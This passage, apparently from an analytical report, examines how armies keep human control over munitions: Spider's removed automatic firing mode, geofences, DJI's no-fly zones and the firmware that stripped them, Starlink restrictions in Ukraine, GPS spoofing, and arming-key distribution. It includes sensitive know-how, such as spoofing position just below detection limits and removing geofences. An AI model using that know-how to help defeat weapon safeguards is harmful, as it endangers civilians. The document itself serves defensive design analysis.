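3. Soldiers in observation and listening posts try to identify the intruder, as an Army officer explains in Shephard Media's *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)*.
4. The operator fires one or more grenades, which may be lethal or non-lethal, or does nothing.

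A farmer who walks into the field can therefore survive if an observer recognizes him, but waiting for identification also delays firing on an enemy. Suppose the observer needs 15 seconds to identify an intruder and the operator needs another five to fire. An enemy soldier running at 3 metres per second will be 60 metres past the wire by then, and the operator may have to use a different unit.

A unit's battery lasts at least 30 days. When the battery runs down, the unit stops working permanently, so the field expires if the operator does nothing for long enough.

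### The automatic mode

Spider did not always need an operator for each shot. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports each year on how weapons perform in soldiers' hands. *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, in the report for 2005, describes a control unit with two settings. The operator could keep control of every shot or direct the munitions to respond to intruders by themselves. By 2007, DOT&E was describing the second setting as available only "if authorized".

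In the setting the Army called "battle override", Spider fired its grenades as soon as anyone touched a tripwire, so one human decision covered every later intruder. In effect, the operator issued a token limited only by the edges of the field and the life of the batteries. Defense Industry Daily points out that this mode would have conflicted with the Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States has not signed.

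In July 2008, the Army announced that it would field Spider without the override. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the Army explained that soldiers did not need the automatic mode to protect themselves. DOT&E instead attributes the change to "congressional interest" and budget decisions. Both explanations may be true, but the Army clearly missed the mode. It awarded a two-year contract to find ways to compensate for the loss, and a council of senior officers changed the number of casualties Spider had to be able to cause to a level it could reach with an operator. After testing the new version in 2009, DOT&E concluded that the loss of the mode, together with the system's complexity, reduced a unit's ability to control and fight a munition field.

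### What the tests found

The table lists the main operational tests. The last two are of an upgraded version, Increment 1A, with a new control unit.

| Test | Main findings |
|---|---|
| March–April 2007, Fort Hood | Software, hardware and manuals too complex; jamming affected control of the field |
| February–March 2009, Fort Bragg | First test without the automatic mode; system hard to operate and supply |
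| May 2010, Fort Leonard Wood | Success in 15 of 16 missions, but 22 of 43 new units disabled themselves by mistake |
| October–November 2012 | Effective and suitable for use in the field; earlier faults corrected |
| May 2016, Fort Bliss (upgrade) | No serious failure in 13 of 20 missions, or 65 percent, against a required 96 percent |
| October 2018, Fort Campbell (upgrade) | No serious failure in 59 percent of missions, against a required 91 percent |

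In the 2010 test, soldiers set up and maintained their fields and achieved lethal effects in nearly every mission, so the weapon was still useful even though it had to wait for an operator's command. But DOT&E noted that the results depended on good communication between observers and the operator, and on clear rules about when to fire.

The tamper protection caused much of the trouble. A control unit disables itself permanently if someone interferes with it, and ordinary handling triggered this in 22 cases. At the same rate, a full field of 63 units would lose about 32 before an enemy arrived. Some nuclear locks can also disable their weapons, but those weapons stayed on guarded bases with trained crews, while platoons in the field operated Spider with software that DOT&E considered too complex.

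The Army also wanted to reuse each unit up to seven times before repair, but only nine of 30 units met this requirement. A platoon running 20 units and a repeater for 60 hours could use up 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400. Soldiers also lost their skill with the system unless they practised regularly. DOT&E was still reporting this problem in 2011, the year the first brigade officially received Spider.

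The Army corrected the worst of these faults. After the 2012 test, DOT&E judged the original Spider effective, lethal and suitable for use in the field. The operator still fired every shot, so this is good evidence that requiring a new command for each attack can work over a short radio link.

It is harder to say how much of the earlier trouble came from the rule that an operator must fire every shot, because these reports do not compare the same field with and without the automatic mode. An automatic Spider would still have needed batteries and tamper protection, and its software might have been just as bad. However, it would have depended much less on the control station and the radio. Under the rule, the failure of one laptop can prevent all 378 launchers from firing.

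### The upgrade that failed

The Army then decided to upgrade the control station, and the upgrade made it less reliable. In 2016, DOT&E recorded serious failures in seven of twenty 72-hour missions. Bad luck is an implausible explanation, even for such a small test, because a system with the required 96 percent success rate would fail seven or more of 20 missions in only about one test in 125,000.

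The upgrade was also supposed to show other units where Spider fields were. Spider's unclassified network had no approved connection to the Army's classified command network, so commanders could not see the fields in real time. The Army eventually dropped the requirement.

In June 2018, the Army lowered the required success rate from 96 to 91 percent. DOT&E estimated the actual rate at 81 percent from developmental tests, and recommended correcting the software instead of telling soldiers to work around its faults. In October, an engineer platoon attached to an infantry company used the system in 16 missions, including ambushes and the defence of a perimeter. The rate fell to 59 percent, which suggests that the earlier tests were less demanding than use by ordinary soldiers.

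During these missions, Spider contributed to the platoon's response to 60 percent of intrusions, a lower rate than the original version achieved in 2012. DOT&E reported that soldiers found the system difficult to use and that leaders did not trust it. In an earlier test, after 15 days of continuous use, half the required 30, the control unit had slowed down so much that it could no longer respond effectively to intruders.

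DOT&E also found that the link was vulnerable to electronic warfare, and that an enemy who got hold of the control unit could exploit other vulnerabilities through a cyber attack. The second problem applies to any weapon that waits for a human command, because the device that sends the commands becomes a target.

The Army planned to retest the upgrade before its full release, scheduled for the summer of 2021, but the budget request of May 28, 2021 ended procurement of Spider first. Spider was one of seven cancelled programmes described in Munoz's *Pentagon budget 2022*, and cancelling all seven saved only $47.8 million. Breaking Defense's *Army Modernization Budget Drops $4.2B; Budget Drops $3.6B Overall* (2021) reports that the Army left open a return for one of the cancelled programmes, a jamming pod, but not for Spider. Neither article attributes the cancellation to the test results, though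 they probably made Spider easier to cut.

The original version stayed in use. Armstrong, an Army officer, still listed it in slides from 2023 as one way to set off other munitions.

### A timer instead of an operator

The Army's next munition of this kind, the XM204, fires without an operator's command. It attacks vehicles rather than people, so it is not a direct replacement for Spider. According to Breaking Defense's *Army pushes ahead with landmine that attacks from above* (2022), a soldier places it by hand and sets a timer for up to 15 days, as on older American mines. Its sensors detect the sound and ground vibration of heavy vehicles within 100 metres, and a radar locates the vehicle. The XM204 then launches one of its four submunitions, which uses its own sensor to aim at the vehicle's roof.

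Nobody approves each XM204 attack, so one can occur 15 days after the human command that led to it. The weapon's sensors respond to heavy wheeled vehicles as well as tracked ones, and it is unclear how well it would distinguish an army truck from one carrying aid. *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release* (Chambers, 2026) reports that soldiers in Germany received the first XM204s on December 4, 2025.

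A planned successor would bring back the radio. The Defense Post (2022) reports that one control station should handle at least 12 fields up to 5 km away. The manufacturer, Textron, describes this as keeping a soldier in the loop, the phrase the Army used for Spider, but the soldier's role may be quite different. In Textron's example, a soldier switches the munition off so that friendly troops can pass. If that is the radio's main use, jamming it will leave the munition live, whereas jamming Spider prevents it from firing.

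The Army's plans have since become more ambitious. At a meeting with manufacturers in February 2026, officials wanted to demonstrate an "autonomous terrain shaping capability" within a year. *Industry experts collaborate to plan successful future for Terrain Shaping* (Barth, 2026) lists autonomous placement and safe passage among the capability's features, which leaves open who would decide on each shot.

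American policy no longer strongly favors operator control either. Common Dreams reports that a memo from defense secretary Hegseth, dated December 2, 2025, ended the Biden administration's prohibition on anti-personnel mines. The Pentagon's text still rules out persistent mines but allows any that can both self-destruct and self-deactivate, so a mine with a self-destruct timer and a battery that runs down qualifies without an operator.

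### A fixed field and a moving drone

Spider operated in nearly ideal conditions for a weapon that needs a human command to fire. Its munitions never moved, and soldiers could position the operator and the repeater and test the connection before an enemy arrived. If the link failed, the platoon still had its rifles. Even so, jamming was a problem in tests as early as 2007.

A drone's link is much easier to jam than Spider's because the drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A Spider unit 2 km from both its operator and a jammer of equal power receives the two signals at equal strength. A drone 20 km from its operator and 1 km from the same jammer receives the operator's signal 400 times weaker than the jammer's. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can make up only part of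 this difference. The drone may also drop behind trees or buildings just before it strikes, which can cut the link without any jamming.

Suppose 60 percent of drones lose their link before the final dive. An army that required a live command at that moment would have to launch 250 drones to make 100 attacks. At $2,000 each, the extra 150 would cost $300,000.

The war in Ukraine has produced two answers to this problem, one of which is to protect the link. Both armies fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the operator's video and commands, so radio jamming cannot interrupt them. The operator can then approve or break off an attack until the last moment, much as Spider's operator can. But the fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range. The loitering munition over the valley would need 108 km of fibre to search for an hour.

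The other answer is to let the drone finish its attack without the link. In the mildest form, called terminal guidance, the operator selects a target on the video while the connection still works, and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres. Some systems, such as the Russian V2U and the AI-guided drones that Semafor described, reportedly go further and choose their own targets.

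With terminal guidance, a human still chooses each target, as with Spider, only some seconds earlier. If a drone locks on 300 metres away and flies at 30 metres per second, the command is ten seconds old at impact. An arming lock could enforce this with a token that the officer signs when she selects the target and that expires after 15 seconds. She could not call the drone back if the link failed during those seconds. A drone that chose its own target after losing contact would need a token that stayed valid for much longer, and no one would have looked at the target before the drone attacked.

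## Geofences and false position signals

The longer a token stays valid without contact, the more depends on its limit of area, because nobody can call the drone back if it strays over the next village. A geofence is a boundary outside which a device or a network blocks some function. It needs four things:

1. *A stored boundary*, such as the coordinates of the valley's corners. In a token, the officer's signature protects them from alteration.
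2. *A position estimate*, usually from a satellite receiver.
3. *A rule* for comparing the position with the boundary.
4. *An action at the edge.* A quadcopter can stop and hover, while a drone with fixed wings has to turn. An arming lock would make the warhead safe and let the drone fly on.

A keep-in zone allows the function only inside the boundary, while a keep-out zone forbids it there. The difference matters most when the drone's position is unknown. A keep-in rule keeps the warhead safe until the lock determines that the drone is inside the zone. The usual keep-out rule allows an attack until the lock determines that the drone is in a forbidden area, so without a position it can attack anywhere. An order for the valley should therefore use a keep-in zone, with keep-out zones cut out of it for a hospital or a refugee camp.

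A network can also enforce a geofence from outside the device, by denying service to a device in the wrong place. The holder can't remove this fence by changing the device's software, but it blocks only functions that need the network.

### The safety margin

The lock has to act before the drone reaches the boundary, so the usable area is smaller than the one on the map. A simple rule for the margin is:

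margin = speed × reaction time + 3 × position error

The reaction time runs from the position measurement until the warhead is safe. The position error is the standard deviation, a measure of typical error, in the direction of the boundary. At 30 metres per second with a two-second reaction time, the drone travels 60 metres before the warhead is safe. Three standard deviations of 10 metres each add 30 metres, so the margin is 90 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the drone will be more than three standard deviations closer to the boundary than measured about once in 740 approaches. If all 10,000 drones approached the boundary once and used the whole margin, 13 or 14 would cross it with live warheads.

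Two seconds is realistic only if the lock can make the warhead safe again during the final dive. If arming is irreversible and happens ten seconds before impact, the margin must cover all ten seconds and grows to 330 metres.

The position error grows much faster when the drone loses its satellite signals. The drone can then fall back on inertial navigation, which measures acceleration and rotation to calculate its movement since the last known position. Sensor errors accumulate in this calculation. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration puts the position off by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. Suppose *a* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, and the valley is 3 km wide.

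| Time without satellites | Position error | Margin | Usable width of the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 90 m | 2,820 m |
| 1 minute | 28 m | 144 m | 2,712 m |
| 2 minutes | 82 m | 306 m | 2,388 m |
| 5 minutes | 460 m | 1,440 m | 120 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,810 m | 5,490 m | None |

A 20-minute order would therefore last only about five minutes under satellite jamming, because after that the lock could no longer confirm that the drone was inside the valley. Sensors ten times as accurate would extend this to about 16 minutes. On real drones, rotation sensor errors make the drift worse, but a camera or airspeed measurements can reduce it.

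### DJI's no-fly zones

The longest record of geofencing comes from DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's civilian drones. DJI introduced its system in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a stored map of restricted areas, such as those around airports, and would not fly into them (Fortune, 2015). DJI meant these keep-out zones to prevent accidents.

In 2017 DJI seems to have tried geofences against an adversary. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reports that new no-fly zones appeared in late February, while Iraqi troops were fighting to retake Mosul, and that two of them covered the whole city. The zones were easy to avoid, since users could switch off GPS or decline to install the update, according to iHLS's *The Cost of Limiting Drone's Traveling Abilities*. Switching off GPS would not have worked against a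 keep-in zone.

In July 2023 a group called Russian Hackers for the Front began publishing tools for DJI drones. Within weeks it released "1001", a modified version of the Mavic 3's firmware, the software built into the drone. According to an account from Tufts University, 1001 removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and hid the drone from equipment that detects DJI's identification signal. It also allowed flight without GPS, so that false satellite signals could not mislead the drone. A soldier may therefore have a good reason to install firmware that removes a geofence, even if he does not intend to fly across it.

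Nobody has verified how widely the firmware spread. Its developers claimed over 90,000 modified drones by August 2024, though the analyst Samuel Bendett doubted this figure, according to DroneXL (2024). By March 2025 they claimed about 200,000. The Record reports that service centres installed the firmware from laptops connected to a remote server, which attackers probably targeted in July 2025. Although the developers had broken DJI's central control, this server was a central weak point in their own system.

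On January 13, 2025, DJI stopped enforcing its zones in the United States. Its drones there now warn operators but let them decide whether to proceed. DJI (2025) explains that flight rules were sparse in 2013, but aviation authorities now publish their own zones, and Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, makes enforcement easier. The company had already made similar changes in Britain and several EU countries from January 2024. It also had a commercial reason. A DJI spokesman had admitted, in remarks quoted by iHLS, that the company had surely lost customers who didn't want a system restricting where they could fly.

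Hunterbrook's *CHINA'S DJI, WORLD'S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* argues against the change because ordinary users can now fly over airports, military bases and wildfires, and hundreds of sensitive sites may have to buy their own defences. The change came days after a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over California. Hunterbrook is right that identifying a careless pilot afterwards doesn't prevent the collision. DJI's argument is reasonable for hobbyists, since most will obey a warning and can be fined if they don't. It fails for weapons because an enemy who has captured a drone will ignore both warnings and fines.

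DJI's fence was also part of software that the owner could replace. A lock on a separate chip, with a keep-in zone, would be much harder to defeat, but it would still need position data.

### Starlink as a fence

The war in Ukraine has also tested geofences enforced by a network. When Russia fitted attack drones with mobile modems and Ukrainian SIM cards, Ukraine searched its phone traffic for cards moving at high speed and cut them off, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). Speed helps distinguish a drone's SIM card from one in a soldier's phone, which does not move at 100 km/h in a trench.

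Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, can block a terminal by its location, identity or speed. It offers no service in Russia, so a drone that relies on it loses its link at the border. SpaceX can also move the boundary. *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, a Reuters investigation published by Mint, reports that staff disabled at least a hundred terminals on Musk's order while Ukraine was retaking territory around Kherson. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian official blamed the shutdown for a failed encirclement. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify an error.

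Russia had no official access, but its troops smuggled in terminals. In autumn 2025 they began mounting them on cheap Molniya-2 drones, which could then hunt vehicles 20 to 80 km behind the Ukrainian lines. Ukraine and SpaceX responded in early February 2026 with two measures:

- *A speed limit.* Meduza describes a terminal that restarts after two minutes above 90 km/h. Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks* gives the limit as 75 km/h. The drone over the valley flies at 108 km/h, so under the first rule it would cover 3.6 km before losing its link.
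- *A whitelist.* Only registered terminals would work in Ukraine. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* told communications officers to register theirs through DELTA, a military system, and civilians with several terminals to bring them all to a government office.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) dates the block to February 1, while OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, dates it to February 5. The speed limit probably came first and the whitelist a few days later.

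The whitelist also blocked legitimate users. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence guide *How to complete Starlink verification* warned of delays of up to 48 hours and offered no way to check whether a terminal was on the list. Some Ukrainian soldiers lost service because they had not registered private terminals, although OSW reports that a defence ministry adviser said the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems.

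The effect on Russian forces is disputed. The same adviser called the block a catastrophe for them, but in The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, one Ukrainian soldier expected to gain only a few weeks and others saw no drop in Russian assaults. Russia's defence ministry claimed that its drone units had not suffered at all, which angered Russian war bloggers, according to blue News. Ukraine recaptured 201 square kilometres from February 11 to 15, its fastest gain since June 2023, according to an AFP analysis carried by BSS (2026). The analysts thought the block had probably helped. Ukrainian soldiers told Gwara Media that some of the gains were months old or exaggerated.

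The Institute for the Study of War found that the block was already weakening Russian strikes far behind the front, where drones had depended on Starlink, but was unlikely to end the wider campaign against Ukrainian supply lines. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reports that Russia tried to get terminals onto the whitelist by paying people in Ukraine to register them and blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into doing so. When Ukraine exposes such an agent, it blocks every terminal the agent registered.

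### When the network limits its own customer

Ukraine's fast drones use Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts. On October 14, 2026, their operators found that it no longer worked above 160 km/h. Nobody had warned them. The Kyiv Independent's *'This cannot be a coincidence'* reports that one unit cancelled several missions that day. *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption* (Blann and Morton, 2026) reports that speeds returned to normal on October 24.

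Drone units say the cap came back on November 10. The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* reports that by late November, military sources were describing a speed limit that depended on location. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that above 161 km/h the link shuts off and the drone is lost. Some Ukrainian interceptors also depend on Starshield and cannot catch Russian jet-powered drones at that speed. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that slower attack drones are easier to shoot down, so pilots need more of them for each target.

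SpaceX told Axios that claims of a new limit were "false", according to Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy accuses SpaceX of restricting Starshield terminal speeds*. In *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, Cook (2026) reports that Zelensky said the company had blamed a technical issue. To test that explanation, Ukraine drove terminals through EU countries at over 180 km/h, and they kept working, according to UNN's *Starlink in Ukraine shuts down above 161 km/h*. This makes a general fault unlikely but doesn't rule out a local one, and some pilots did reach 200 km/h over occupied areas while others lost the link at low speed. But a fault would rarely begin at exactly 100 miles per hour, so a deliberate limit is more likely.

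It is still unclear who ordered the October limit. The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the order came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal says Musk gave it. Each side has said publicly that only the other could have given the order. Musk also accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the service for lethal drone strikes, which a Ukrainian adviser disputed.

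An army that let a foreign network enforce the limits on its munitions would face the same risk, and might not learn who had changed those limits. Cutting the link is a poor substitute for an arming lock, because a munition that finds its own targets can keep going without it. The network could limit such a munition indirectly if the lock needed frequent renewals and the network stopped delivering them outside the permitted area. If each renewal lasted five minutes, the drone could fly up to 9 km past the boundary before its lock closed.

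### False positions

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals sent from about 20,000 km away. The signals are so faint on arrival that a small transmitter nearby can block them (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Spoofing is worse for a geofence because the receiver reports a wrong position that looks normal, whereas jamming leaves it with no position at all.

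In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on a small unmanned helicopter at White Sands, New Mexico. The helicopter was hovering when their false signals made its computer calculate that it was rising. The helicopter dropped to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over. Spoofing has since become common. In 2019 the research group C4ADS counted 9,883 suspected cases in Russia, Crimea and Syria, affecting 1,311 civilian ships.

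One defence is to authenticate the signals. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free service that lets receivers check that the navigation data came from Galileo. This prevents an enemy from inventing the data, but he may still be able to rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay. A digital signature alone doesn't prevent this replay attack, because the delayed data still pass the check. The receiver calculates distance from the signal's arrival time, so a delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres.

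Military position signals use an encrypted signal pattern, so an enemy without the key cannot generate a convincing imitation. The enemy could still in principle rebroadcast real signals, though this is harder, and strong jamming still works. The receivers also need secret keys, which an army may not want to put in thousands of drones that could land behind enemy lines.

Inertial sensors receive no outside signal, so an enemy can't spoof them by radio. If the satellite position jumps 2 km in a second while the sensors show steady flight, the lock should reject the new position. A slow change is harder to detect. The sensors in the earlier example drift 18 metres in a minute. Suppose the lock compares the satellite and inertial measurements of each minute's movement, and accepts differences of up to three times that drift, or 54 metres. False signals that stayed just below this limit could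 shift the position by about a kilometre during a 20-minute order.

A tighter limit would produce more false alarms. Even with a limit of three standard deviations, a genuine reading fails about once in 370 checks. If the lock made an independent check every second, it would raise about ten false alarms in an hour's flight. Requiring several failures in a row would prevent most of these, but the lock would accept a false position for a few seconds longer.

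Visual navigation compares the ground below with stored images or tracks how it moves past the camera. It can correct inertial drift without a radio signal. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025) reports that Russia's airborne forces were adding optical navigation to their Chernika-2 drone. Darkness, smoke, fresh snow and changes to the landscape from shelling can defeat visual navigation. The camera usually feeds the computer that selects the targets, so an independent lock would need a second camera and processor, which would add weight and cost to every drone.

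### When the position is doubtful

If the weapon stays locked whenever its position is uncertain, an enemy can disable the drone by jamming satellite signals, even if the order was loaded before launch and needs no radio link. This creates the same kind of sanctuary as jamming the command link. If the weapon arms anyway, the drone may attack outside the area the officer approved.

The risk of the second choice depends mostly on how long the drone has been without a trustworthy position. If its inertial estimate puts it exactly in the middle of the 3 km valley, the drift in the table implies that the chance it is actually outside the valley is about 0.1 percent after five minutes, 9 percent after seven and 41 percent after ten. An army could reasonably accept the first risk, and perhaps the second if only empty hills lie beyond the valley, but by ten minutes the fence is almost useless.

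The lock can therefore keep working after the signals fail for as long as the growing margin still fits between the drone and the nearest boundary. With the same sensors, a drone 500 metres from the boundary would have less than three minutes, while one 2 km inside would have about six. Before launch, the officer can lengthen this time by moving the boundary outwards over empty ground while keeping it tight beside the village. This is better than a lock that relaxes its rule in flight, because she can look at the map first and judge who might be there.

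None of this helps if the drone has accepted a false position, because the lock cannot then detect the error. In areas where spoofing is likely, the crew could load a confirmed position before launch and have the lock ignore satellite signals for the whole flight. The drone would then have only the few minutes during which its inertial sensors stay accurate enough. At 30 metres per second, that is enough time to reach a target about 9 km away but not to search for one for an hour.

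## Distributing keys to large fleets of small munitions

An arming lock can check an order only if the munition and the officer already have the right keys. Supplying keys to 10,000 munitions is a large logistical problem, and much of the work happens in depots and trenches. Each key goes through seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who touches the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A secure computer picks a random number | Nobody |
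| Loading | A technician connects a cable and writes the key into the lock | Factory or depot staff |
| Storage | The munition waits in a crate, perhaps for years | Guards and stocktakers |
| Use | The crew load an order and test the lock | The launch crew, minutes before take-off |
| Change | A new key replaces the old one | Nobody, if the munition is switched on and in radio range; otherwise depot staff |
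| Loss | Headquarters learns that a munition is missing and stops trusting its keys | Possibly the enemy |
| Destruction | The warhead explodes, or the lock erases the key | Nobody, or the crew if the drone comes back |

At two minutes per munition, loading keys into the whole fleet takes 333 hours, or about eight weeks for one technician. Changing the keys by hand takes another 333 hours, plus the time to find and open the crates.

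### What one captured munition gives away

How much damage a capture does depends on how the army shares out its keys.

| Scheme | What each munition stores | What a captor can do with the keys from one munition |
|---|---|---|
| One fleet key | The same secret as all the others | Forge orders for the whole fleet |
| Individual keys | A secret that only it and headquarters know | Forge orders for that munition |
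| Public key | A key that checks signatures but can't make them | Nothing; he still can't sign an order |

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 munitions land intact behind enemy lines, and enemy engineers have a 1 percent chance of extracting the key from each. If the whole fleet shares one key, they have an 87 percent chance of extracting it from at least one munition, which would expose the entire fleet. If each munition has its own key, they would extract two keys on average, exposing only munitions they already hold.

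If each of 10,000 munitions has its own key, headquarters has to guard all the keys and get the right ones to the right officers. A battalion that lends 50 drones to its neighbour must also send 50 keys. Headquarters can avoid storing the list by calculating each key from a master key and the munition's serial number, but then anyone who steals the master key can calculate them all.

The public-key scheme is the best of the three for orders, but it still needs protection in two places. One is the public key inside the munition. A captor who replaces it with his own can sign orders that the lock will accept. A bribed depot worker could do the same to hundreds of munitions before launch.

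The private key at the command post also needs protection. If one private key can sign for the whole fleet, stealing it is as bad as extracting a fleet key, although the army has to guard it in only one place. Headquarters can limit the damage with certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular officer, and it can add limits, such as "munitions 4001 to 4100, until 31 October". Each munition stores only headquarters' public key, which it uses to check the officer's certificate. It then checks her order with the public key in that certificate. A thief who takes her signing device can misuse at most those 100 munitions, and only until 31 October.

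### Changing a key that every munition shares

An army might still want one shared key for encryption, so that a single broadcast could tell every munition in the air about a new no-strike area without revealing it to the enemy. The broadcast would also need a signature, because an enemy who captured one munition could extract the shared key and use it to forge messages. After a capture, headquarters has to give the other 9,999 munitions a new shared key. The obvious way is to send each one a separate message, encrypted with its individual key.

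A key tree needs far fewer messages. Wallner, Harder and Agee (1999), in *Key Management for Multicast*, recommended this method while working at the National Security Agency (NSA), which approves encryption for American forces. Take a fleet of eight munitions. Each has its own key. Each pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) also shares a key, each group of four shares another, and all eight share the fleet key, so every munition stores four keys. If the enemy captures munition 3, headquarters replaces the three shared keys it held, starting with the smallest group:

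1. It sends a new pair key to munition 4, encrypted with munition 4's own key. This takes one message.
2. It sends a new key for the first group of four twice. One copy uses the new pair key, so that munition 4 can read it, and the other uses the pair key of munitions 1 and 2.
3. It sends a new fleet key twice. One copy uses the new key of the first four, and the other uses the existing key of munitions 5 to 8.

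The total is five messages instead of seven. The captor can record all five but can't read any of them, because each uses a key that munition 3 never held.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the fleet. A tree for 10,000 munitions needs 14 levels, because 14 doublings give 16,384 places. Removing one munition takes at most 2 × 14 − 1 = 27 messages, or 14 if headquarters bundles several keys into each message. Over a 1 kbit/s radio link, 9,999 messages of 64 bytes would take 85 minutes to send, while 27 would take 14 seconds. Each munition stores at most 15 keys, or 480 bytes.

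Wallner and colleagues point out that the groups can follow a military hierarchy. If each battalion has its own branch of the tree, headquarters can use that branch's key to reach only that battalion, much as a group code in some nuclear locks opens one set of weapons.

They also warn that the method can work poorly on a noisy network, because a munition must decrypt each new key before it can read the next. Munition 4 in the example needs three messages, while munitions 5 to 8 need only one. If each message reaches any given drone 95 percent of the time, about 950 drones in the large fleet will miss the new fleet key, compared with 500 if headquarters messages each drone separately. Repeating the messages prevents most of these failures, and the tree needs so few messages that headquarters can send each one ten times.

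A harder problem is that most of the fleet can't receive key changes. A drone in a crate with its battery disconnected will miss every change, so the crew must update its keys before launch. Headquarters may also not know when to change the key. Loitering munitions disappear over enemy territory every day, and an operator who has lost the video often can't tell whether a drone exploded or landed in a field. If the army treats 50 uncertain losses a day as captures, even a tree with bundled keys could need about 400 messages a day. Signed orders avoid this work because a captured public key doesn't need to be replaced.

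### Half a second or 37 seconds

Signatures also take up space, and how much depends on the type. Many current systems use elliptic-curve signatures, which rest on different mathematics from the earlier toy example and need only 64 bytes. But a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key, which a captor can read in any wreck. Post-quantum signatures, which mathematicians believe can resist such a computer, are much longer.

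| Proof attached to the order | Length | Time at 1 kbit/s | Distance the drone flies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-key authentication code | 16 bytes | 0.13 seconds | 4 m |
| Elliptic-curve signature | 64 bytes | 0.5 seconds | 15 m |
| ML-DSA-44 (post-quantum) | 2,420 bytes | 19 seconds | 580 m |
| ML-DSA-87 (post-quantum) | 4,627 bytes | 37 seconds | 1,110 m |

Long signatures are also easier to jam. If the radio sends 64-byte packets and 99 percent of them arrive, the elliptic-curve signature arrives complete 99 percent of the time and the longest one only 48 percent. The drone can request the missing packets, but that takes more time and requires it to transmit.

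US national security systems must use ML-DSA-87, which has the longest signature in the table, at every classification level, according to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). Under US law, these systems include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The requirement covers new purchases from January 1, 2027. Unless NSA makes an exception, equipment that can't support the new algorithms must be phased out by the end of 2030, and using the algorithms becomes mandatory a year later. Stern (2026) repeated these dates in slides for a conference in March and noted that some product lines may get their own timeline.

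NSA says it doesn't know when a quantum computer that can break current signatures will exist. The danger of forged orders is probably small for a drone that an army buys in spring and uses by autumn. A forged order matters only before the drone flies, so an enemy gains nothing by recording signatures today and breaking them in ten years. The danger is greater for a munition that may sit in a bunker for twenty years, especially if nobody can update the code that checks its orders. Similarly, NSA treats firmware signatures as urgent because many devices use the same method of checking signatures throughout their lives.

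The simplest way to deal with long signatures is to load the order by cable before launch, when a few thousand bytes take a fraction of a second. The officer's certificate should be loaded at the same time, because with ML-DSA-87 it adds at least 7,200 bytes, or nearly another minute by radio. In flight, the munition needs only short messages that renew or withdraw the order. These can use authentication codes based on the munition's individual key, which quantum computers threaten much less. For some commercial systems, NSA considers secret keys loaded in advance a better short-term option than unvalidated post-quantum products.

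A hash chain would allow short renewals without storing a secret in the munition. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. Before launch, the officer's computer picks a secret number and applies the function to it eleven times, each time to the previous result. The signed order contains the final value and a timetable. The first five minutes need no renewal, and each earlier value in the chain extends the order to a fixed later time. To renew, the officer transmits the value before the one the lock holds, and the lock applies the function once and checks that the two match. If one renewal is lost, the lock can apply the function twice to the next. Eleven renewals cover the rest of an hour's flight, and each 48-byte message takes 0.4 seconds to send.

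A captor can't extend such an order, because the lock never holds the next value. But the officer can't use the chain to change the area or the target class, and NSA would have to approve the design. Shorter post-quantum signatures may not help American designers much. One, FN-DSA, takes about 670 bytes in its smaller version, but NSA thinks implementation errors are more likely to weaken it and doesn't expect to approve it.

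### Rules written for radios in safes

Armies already have strict rules for cryptographic equipment, but those rules are poorly suited to cheap munitions. The DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to allies, uses the term "controlled cryptographic items" for devices such as secure radios with an NSA-certified module inside. A device without a key is unclassified, but once someone loads a key, it takes on that key's classification and soldiers have to guard it accordingly.

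*Cryptographic system for secure command and control of remotely controlled devices* (Weinstein, Zagami and Weader, 2021), a patent by engineers at the American research laboratory Draper, cites a 2011 Pentagon instruction that requires Type 1 encryption, the NSA's highest grade, for the control links of armed drones. The patent explains why Type 1 encryption fails for small weapons. Units have to keep Type 1 devices under physical control at all times, which is impossible with a weapon that may land unexploded near the enemy. The devices are also too large for small guided rounds. Their keys usually depend on certificates that expire, after which any munition already loaded with them becomes useless.

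Their alternative is to store munitions without a mission key and load one at the last moment:

1. The factory gives each munition its own private key and puts a label or a short-range radio tag on the outside, which identifies the matching public key.
2. At launch, the crew's control unit reads the label, makes a random key for this mission and encrypts it with the public key, so that only this munition can decrypt it.
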